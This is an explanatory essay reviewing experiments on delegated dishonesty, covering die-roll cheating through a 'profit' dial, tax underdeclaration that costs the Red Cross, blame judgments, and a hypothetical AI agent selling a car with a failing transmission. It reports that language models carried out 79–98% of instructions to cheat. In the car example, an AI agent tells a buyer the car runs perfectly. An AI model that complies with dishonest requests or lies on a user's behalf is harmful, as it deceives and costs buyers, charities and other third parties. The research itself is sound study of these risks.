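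The number of separate lies may be one reason. Two of the ten rolls were sixes, so a participant who reported the rolls herself had to enter eight false numbers to get the full 60 cents. A participant who set rules had to enter only five. People may also feel less responsible for a false report when a program submits it, much as dictators seem to feel less responsible when someone else takes part in the decision.

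Vagueness could explain at most the other 60 points, and probably fewer, because the three kinds of instruction also differ in other ways. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) object in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* that writing six rules, picking one of three datasets and moving a dial are too different for the comparison to show why people cheated more.

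### Do people choose the machine for cover?

People were no more likely to use the program when it allowed them to be vague. Köbis and colleagues had predicted an increase, which would be expected if people were looking for an excuse. In the second study, 104 of the 195 people who could write rules used the program, as did 103 of the 201 who could pick training examples and 99 of the 200 who could set the dial. These figures make an increase of more than about six percentage points unlikely, even though participants had seen how the program worked before they decided.

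People who chose to use the dial were also about as honest as those who had to use it in the first study. Using the dial therefore seems to have changed how people behaved. If it had mainly attracted people who already wanted to cheat, those who chose it should have been less honest than those who had to use it.

Giving people a choice may still reduce cheating. If the 101 people who declined the dial were as honest as those who never had the option, about 43% of everyone who could have used the dial cheated, compared with 88% when everyone had to use it and about 5% when nobody could. Köbis and colleagues recommend always giving people the option of doing such tasks themselves. In their later studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the tasks themselves.

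### What the dial measures

Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. Someone who set it at random would choose that position 14% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

However, random settings can't be the whole explanation. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial, twice the share that chance would produce. Köbis and colleagues also found the same pattern in the average numbers reported, which don't depend on where they drew the line between honesty and cheating.

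The dial may also have suggested that cheating was acceptable. A waiter given a dial running from "accurate bills" to "maximum profit" might reasonably conclude that the restaurant's owner didn't mind a padded bill. Participants could likewise have thought that the experimenters expected some of them to choose profit. The dial named profit openly as a goal and was vague only about the false reports needed to get it.

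In one of two checks on their materials, Köbis and colleagues changed the labels on the dial to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". The results were similar, so the original results weren't due to the word "maximize" or to confusion about what "accuracy" meant. But the new labels, like the old ones, presented profit as a goal that participants could choose, so this check can't rule out that the dial made cheating seem acceptable.

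In the other check, a separate group predicted how the program would behave after training on each set of examples. The most common prediction was correct for each of the three sets. So it's unlikely that most people who chose the dishonest examples misunderstood them, but the check doesn't show what people expected from the dial.

Participants also rated how guilty and responsible they felt, but Köbis and colleagues could not clearly interpret the answers. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence that the dial increased cheating by protecting people's self-image.

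### Showing people what each setting does

Engelmann and colleagues, including two researchers from the original study, tested the dial separately with 788 people, who all had to use it. Half of them could first preview the false numbers that the program would report at each setting. Independently of the preview, half saw the original labels and half saw "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". Each row of the table averages over the other comparison, so the results for the preview include people who saw either set of labels.

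| Version of the dial | Average setting (1 = honest, 7 = all sixes) | Chose 1 | Chose 7 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | 4.09 | 22% | 24% | 48p |
| Preview | 4.28 | 20% | 27% | 49p |
| "Accuracy" and "profit" | 4.80 | 11% | 31% | 51p |
| "Honesty" and "cheating" | 3.56 | 30% | 20% | 46p |

The preview did not reduce cheating (p = 0.29). Its effect plausibly lies between a reduction of less than a fifth of a setting and an increase of about half a setting. Participants did use the preview, trying 7.5 settings on average before they decided, compared with 2.8 among those without it. Not knowing what the program would do therefore can't have been much of an excuse. In the hidden-information game, by contrast, people became less generous when they could avoid learning the facts.

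The new labels reduced cheating substantially, which fits the idea that people had been relying on a convenient interpretation, since it is easier to think of oneself as liking profit than as cheating. But participants could also tell from the word "cheating" what the experimenters thought of the high settings. Without that label, some may have sincerely believed that the purpose of the task was to make a profit.

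Even with the word "cheating" on the dial, 70% of participants asked for at least some false reports, compared with only about 25% of those who used explicit rules in the original studies. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the dial encourages cheating for reasons other than uncertainty or flattering labels. The dial has five intermediate settings, so a person can cheat a little without deciding which roll to lie about. About 20% chose the exact middle with either pair of labels, so some people may have picked it as a compromise, or without much thought.

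With the original labels, participants earned an average of 51 pence. They would have earned 35 pence by being honest and 60 by cheating as much as possible, so they took 64% of what they could have gained by lying. The figure was about 23% in the 90 studies pooled by Abeler and colleagues, where people reported for themselves.

### Instructions in people's own words

The third study by Köbis and colleagues is more relevant to chatbots than the dial, because people usually instruct a chatbot in ordinary language. Each of the 390 participants reported ten rolls themselves and wrote one instruction for a chatbot and another for a human agent. Participants later stated what they had wanted each agent to report, and the researchers used these answers to classify the instructions.

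About 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, which is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the 84% to 88% of people who cheated with the dial. Participants could have written "get me as much as you can" and left the method to the chatbot, but being free to write vaguely didn't lead to as much cheating as the dial did. The researchers classified the instructions by how much cheating they asked for, not by how vague they were, so the result doesn't show whether people who wrote vaguely wanted more cheating than people who wrote precisely.

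Participants had also watched short videos of agents carrying out honest and dishonest instructions. Seeing what a hint leads to may have made it harder for them to pretend that their own hints were innocent. But the videos may also have made asking for cheating seem normal.

The 25% figure is based on what participants said they had meant. GPT-4 also classified the instructions and put the figure at 26%, but human readers judged 40% of them to be requests for cheating. Most of the extra cases were requests for partial cheating. Some participants may have written a hint and later claimed, or persuaded themselves, that they had meant it honestly. But readers may also have seen hints that nobody intended, and only a fifth of the instructions had a second reader. The readers' figure is still less than half the rate of cheating with the dial.

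Participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human agent (p = 0.12). Each participant wrote instructions for both, so a wish to be consistent may have hidden a small difference. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan describes AI as a psychological buffer between people and their actions. The die-roll experiments show that people cheat more when they delegate a report than when they make it themselves, but not that a machine is a better buffer than a person.

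Experiments with other tasks have found different effects of machines on people's behavior. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that delegating made people more cooperative in a game where a group must avoid a shared loss. It also cites a study by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they interacted with a machine instead of a person. The effect may therefore depend on whether the machine acts on a person's behalf or receives that person's report.

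### When a charity loses the money

In their fourth study, Köbis and colleagues used a tax task in which cheating hurt a charity, whereas lying about a die roll costs only the researchers money. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. The experimenters taxed 35% of the declared amount and gave the tax to the Red Cross, which participants strongly supported on average. As in the third study, each participant made one declaration personally and wrote instructions for a chatbot and a human agent.

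The 695 participants in the analysis wrote 1,390 instructions, and in 307 of these (22%) they asked the agent to declare less than the full income. That is close to the 25% in the die-roll study, so the cost to the Red Cross does not seem to have made people much more honest. But the tasks differ in other ways, and people may find it easier to justify keeping money they have worked for.

In this study, participants did ask the chatbot to cheat slightly more than the human agent. On average, they wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0% (p = 0.001). For every dollar earned, the Red Cross would get 29.0 cents through the chatbot and 29.8 cents through the human agent, compared with 35 cents if everyone were honest. Neither GPT-4 nor human readers could detect this difference in the instructions.

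The researchers also excluded 257 people whose instructions made no sense, such as asking the agent to change the tax rate. Most had probably misunderstood the task, but a few may have been trying to pay less.

The tax study did not include a dial, so we don't know whether people would use one as freely when the cheating takes money from a charity. They might hold back because the victim is obvious. But a dial marked "maximize profit" might make it easier to forget about the Red Cross.

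### Agents that carry out dishonest instructions

A request to cheat works only if the agent complies, and human agents complied much less often than language models did. In the die-roll study, human agents carried out 42% of the instructions that asked for a six every time, although they could earn a bonus for doing what the instruction's writer wanted. GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a later test of four models, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of such instructions, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98%. The most effective way to prevent this was to end the instruction with a sentence explicitly banning false reports, but someone who wants to cheat has no reason to add one. All four models came out before the end of 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to what current models do.

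The gap in the tax study arose because human agents more often declared part of the income. According to a figure in the manuscript by Köbis and colleagues, when an instruction asked the agent to declare nothing, human agents made a partial declaration in 39% of cases and machines in only 4%. Both refused equally often, declaring the full income 35% of the time. The human agents may have been looking for a compromise between honesty and the instruction, or unsure what the instruction's author wanted.

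*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will most likely increase as people delegate more, partly because developers design AI systems to please their users. Whether this happens depends on whether newer models still comply with requests to cheat and which models people choose. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants picked an agent after seeing the agents' past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and chose completely dishonest ones more often when the agents were machines. The clients who hired agents that shared little with recipients behaved similarly.

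A model that refuses to cheat may therefore lose users to one that doesn't. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, show mathematically how it could lose all of them, even if many people want it at first. In their theory, some people are willing to cooperate if they expect others to do the same. Using an AI that can't take advantage of anyone lets them prove that they will cooperate. But selfish people can exploit them by keeping an unrestricted AI. Selfish people then earn more and become more common, until nobody wants the restricted AI. If people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unrestricted AI, everyone may choose the restricted one instead.

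## Which excuses a vague instruction to an AI agent makes available

A user can profit from an agent's dishonesty without asking for it. Suppose a woman is selling a car with a failing transmission. It would sell for $9,000 if it were sound and $6,000 if buyers knew about the fault. She gives an AI agent her paperwork, including a mechanic's report on the transmission, and tells it to "get the best price". When a buyer asks whether the car has any problems, the agent replies that the car runs perfectly, and he pays $9,000.

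Köbis and colleagues mention Rytr, a writing tool that turned users' generic prompts into reviews with detailed false claims. The US Federal Trade Commission approved an order against its maker in 2024.

In the interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers say that a goal such as "maximize profit" gave people "a sort of plausible deniability". The seller could therefore say that she didn't cause the lie, didn't know about it, didn't expect it, or saw nothing wrong with driving a hard bargain. None of the experiments discussed so far put people in her position, so applying their results to her is an inference, which is safer for some of these excuses than for others.

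### Blaming the agent or its developer

If the seller had told the agent to say that the car runs perfectly, she would clearly be responsible for the lie. The instruction "get the best price" leaves the method open, so she can blame the agent for choosing to lie, or the developer for releasing an agent that lies. She can also call the lie bad luck, since the same agent might have answered another buyer honestly.

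*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested whether observers accept this kind of excuse. British and American participants read a story in which an AI hacked bank accounts, and rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI were to blame. A little over 50 people read each version.

| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
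|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| Gave no such goal, and the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Observers blamed the user 37 points less when the user named only the goal. Blame was almost the same when the user named no goal, so asking for money seems not to have increased it. Someone who asks an AI to make money has little reason to expect a bank robbery, so this doesn't show that observers were too lenient. The seller, however, knows about the transmission and earns $3,000 more if nobody mentions it. Observers who knew that would probably blame her more than they blamed the user in the story.

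The user's share also fell when the story included more parties. Participants gave the user lower ratings when the developer had skipped safety tests, although this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. In another version, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing differently. There was no such drop when the user had ordered the hacking. The seller might therefore be blamed less if she uses a system with several visible parts, as long as she hasn't specified the lie.

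These participants only rated stories, whereas *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) let people punish with real money. Its 149 participants in Germany solved puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. That participant could raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

After a bad result, people who had relied on a machine received 44 cents more than people who had relied on themselves (p = 0.041). With a human agent, the difference was 10 cents (p = 0.56). But a rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the gap between those two effects, so the experiment doesn't establish that delegating to a machine protects the decision-maker more than delegating to a person. The mistakes were also honest, and the decision-maker could gain nothing from delegating except a better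 rating.

A more recent experiment is closer to the car sale. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026), 600 people told a human or an AI agent how strongly to favor profit over accuracy when reporting die rolls. False reports could cost a charity money. People made more unethical requests of the AI than of the human, which suggests that the earlier results with the dial also apply when cheating can cost someone other than the researchers money.

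Another 300 people could then pay to flag an instruction, which transferred the gain to the charity. They flagged worse instructions more often, but whether the instruction had gone to a person or an AI made no difference. Leib and colleagues found that selfish advice reduced punishment equally whether it came from a person or an AI. But these observers could see what the principal had asked for. The car's buyer sees only the agent's messages, and even if he later obtained the instruction, "get the best price" would look harmless.

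Working with an AI can also increase the blame a person receives. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a bank's loan team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. In four studies with 1,801 participants in total, people held a human team member 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that team member. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI has less freedom to act. They did not preregister the studies.

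The two sets of stories may lead to different results because the hacking story, unlike the bank story, makes clear who chose the crime. If so, a buyer who knows only that the seller used an AI may assume that the lie was her idea. He may blame her less if the record shows that the agent came up with it.

All this concerns what other people think. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman) comes closer to testing whether people use an AI to feel less responsible themselves. Dictators with $10 could involve ChatGPT in the decision and have it complete the transfer, although this took them much longer. About 35% did, and they gave significantly less than the others. People who held ChatGPT more responsible were more likely to involve it.

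The dictators chose whether to use ChatGPT, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. But generous people were more likely to use it, so its users were not simply the more selfish dictators. The result supports the idea that an AI intermediary can make selfishness more comfortable. It is weak evidence about vagueness, because the dictators were dividing a known sum and did not have to leave any wrongdoing unstated.

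### Leaving the messages unread

The seller can look at the price and ignore the conversation that produced it. This excuse depends on the vague instruction, because if she had told the agent to lie, she would know about the lie without reading the conversation. It also depends on her not reading it, just as a dictator in the hidden-information game has to avoid pressing the button that reveals the other player's payoff.

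The preview that Engelmann and colleagues added to the dial did not reduce cheating, which counts against this excuse. But participants could easily guess what "maximize profit" meant in a die-roll task, and the task had no buyer. The seller has more to learn from her agent's messages, including what it told a particular person who trusted it. None of the experiments with AI agents described so far let people choose whether to read such messages.

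Unread messages would be weak evidence that a seller had a guilty conscience, because people use agents partly to avoid reading and writing dozens of messages. A seller whose car had no faults would probably leave them unread too.

The excuse may also ease her conscience more than it protects her in court. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a principal who fails to supervise an agent that causes harm can be liable for negligent supervision. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. The conversation she never opened may still be on a server if the buyer sues.

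She could also leave the mechanic's report out of the paperwork she gives the agent, so that the agent could truthfully write that it knew of no problems. This has little to do with vagueness, since it would work just as well with a human agent and detailed instructions. It is also harder to excuse, because she would have to remove the report herself.

### Trusting the agent to be honest

A vague instruction lets the seller believe that the agent will mention the transmission because AI companies build in safeguards against lying. If she had ordered the agent to lie, she could hardly claim she expected it to be honest.

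Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found signs that people adjust their opinion of AI when they have a use for it. Participants could choose which of two children's health charities would receive a donation, or delegate the choice. Of the 4,843 Germans and Americans in the sample, 28% delegated when they could leave the choice to an AI, compared with 18% when they could leave it to another person.

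Participants also rated AI's ability to make moral decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate to a person, AI's average rating was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people talked themselves into a better opinion of AI so they could hand over a difficult decision.

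The difference of 0.18 points is small. Participants gave the ratings after deciding, so they may have been defending a choice they had already made. They had no money at stake, so they were at most looking for relief from responsibility. The seller would stand to gain $3,000 by trusting the agent, which might make the bias stronger, but that is an inference.

Her trust could also be justified. The models that Köbis and colleagues tested usually cheated when asked to, but she hasn't asked her agent to cheat. GPT-4 mostly refused after any reminder about honesty, though such reminders had less effect on the three newer models. A user who has seen a current chatbot refuse something dishonest may reasonably expect it to be honest with a buyer, despite the results from those older models.

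The seller can have an excuse without being certain what the agent will do. If she tells herself that it will probably mention the fault, her excuse is risk. If she has no idea how likely that is, her excuse is ambiguity. Experiments without AI have had mixed results on whether unknown odds make a better excuse than known ones. None of the studies with AI agents gave people the odds that an agent would lie, so they don't test whether principals use either excuse.

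The price she expects could show whether she believes what she says. If she is sure the agent will disclose the fault, she should expect $6,000. If she thinks disclosure is 70% likely, she should expect $6,900 (70% of $6,000 plus 30% of $9,000). Someone who says 70% but expects $8,700 is counting on the agent to stay silent or lie nine times out of ten.

Even a sincere estimate of 70% is a poor excuse. The buyer still loses $900 on average, and the seller gains the same amount. She could remove the risk in a few seconds by adding "tell buyers about the transmission" to her instruction. A donor who worries that a charity will waste her gift usually can't prevent it so easily.

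### Calling it a good deal

The "best" price for the car could mean the highest that anyone will pay, or the highest that an informed buyer would accept. The instruction doesn't specify which, so the seller can choose whichever standard suits her once the money arrives. She might decide that buyers are responsible for having a car inspected, or that any price is fair if both sides agreed to it.

AI agents already use this kind of language. In a negotiation over a bag of rice in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an AI seller that could have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price" to an AI buyer that didn't know the seller's limit. That is a markup of about 50%, but calling it fair isn't clearly a lie. Any price between what the seller could get elsewhere and what the buyer would pay elsewhere leaves both better off, and people can disagree about which of those prices is fair.

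A fairness rule is a much better excuse for silence than for a false answer. A seller who thinks buyers should inspect a car can defend not mentioning the transmission, but would find it harder to defend saying that the car runs perfectly. Once the buyer asks a direct question, the seller may need a second excuse, such as blaming the agent.

Researchers have begun to study which standards people apply to AI agents. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged how socially appropriate each choice in two economic games was when a person or a language model made it. The study did not test whether people change these judgments when an agent earns them money.

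The closest behavioral evidence is that people cheated less when the dial was labeled "cheating" instead of "profit". The instruction "get the best price" likewise describes hiding a fault in flattering terms. But neither of the dial's labels gave people a choice between fairness rules.

A vague instruction does little to help the seller use the other two excuses. To get welcome advice, she would have to ask the agent whether she must disclose the fault, and perhaps reword the question until the answer was no, but a four-word instruction avoids that conversation. A near miss requires a fact close to the lie, for example that the transmission worked fine last Sunday, and she has that fact however she words the instruction.

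### How directly the evidence bears on each excuse

The table starts with the excuse that researchers have tested most directly with AI. A high place in the table doesn't mean that an excuse is powerful, and the best evidence on the excuse of not knowing suggests that it isn't.

| Excuse | Closest evidence involving AI | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear causation | Several studies of blame, with mixed results, and one of dictators who used ChatGPT | She never imagined that the agent would lie |
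| Not knowing | A preview of false reports, which did not reduce cheating | She used an agent to save time |
| Convenient belief | Ratings of AI's moral ability, with no money at stake | She has seen chatbots refuse dishonest requests |
| Fairness rules | Norm ratings, and an experiment on the dial's labels | She thinks that buyers expect to haggle and inspect |
| Risk and ambiguity | No test with stated odds among these studies | She never considered the odds, or estimated them honestly |

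A vague instruction can be innocent, because nearly everyone gives short instructions. An honest person selling a sound car would also type "get the best price". Someone selling a faulty car may be in a hurry, or may assume that an agent with the mechanic's report will pass it on. To show that sellers want an excuse, an experimenter would have to find that people give vaguer instructions, or check on the agent less, when they profit from dishonesty.

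### Experiments that could separate the excuses

An experimenter could recreate the sale with small sums. Each participant writes an instruction to an AI agent, which then sells an item with a known fault to another participant. The buyer loses money if nobody tells him about the fault.

In one version, the seller's proceeds go to a stranger. Exley and Kessler used the same kind of comparison to separate inattention from excuses. If people leave out the fault just as often when a stranger benefits, they are probably being brief or careless. The stranger should be picked at random and not have asked for help, because people might otherwise feel they owe the stranger the highest price, as they would a client.

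Another version would show participants the agent's planned answer to the buyer and make them approve or change it. A participant who reads "it has no problems" can no longer say that she didn't know or that she trusted the agent to be honest. In an invented example, these are the shares of buyers who learn about the fault:

| Who gets the money | No preview | Forced preview |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 40% | 70% |
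| A stranger | 60% | 75% |

The preview raises disclosure by 15 points when a stranger gets the money, presumably because some people hadn't realized what the agent would write. If the same share were unaware when their own money was at stake, that would explain half of the 30-point rise in the first row. The other 15 points would come from people who had been relying on ignorance or a convenient belief about the agent.

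Some people would approve the false answer even after reading it. They could still blame the agent for writing it, so another group should have to send the same words under their own names. If fewer people in that group sent the lie, the agent's authorship must have given some people an excuse. Those who sent it anyway might be selfish, or might think that buyers should look after themselves. If they sincerely believed that, they should also be willing to send the lie when the money goes to a stranger.

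An experiment could test risk and ambiguity by varying what participants are told about the odds that the agent lies. Suppose participants earn $2 more for choosing a vague instruction than for choosing one that requires disclosure, whether or not the agent lies. The bonus is fixed so that a more dishonest agent isn't also more profitable. One group learns that the agent lies half the time after a vague instruction, and another learns only that it lies between 10% and 90% of the time. If more people choose the vague instruction in the second group, they are probably assuming that the agent lies less than half the time. Offering them a prize for accurately estimating the odds would show whether they believe it.

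Finally, the experiment should let some participants give an equally vague goal when nobody gains from a lie. The experimenter could fix the price in advance and let them tell the agent to "get a good deal" on the delivery date. If as many of them leave out the fault as when hiding it raises the price, they probably give short instructions out of habit. If many more mention it, brevity alone doesn't explain why people left it out when hiding it raised the price.
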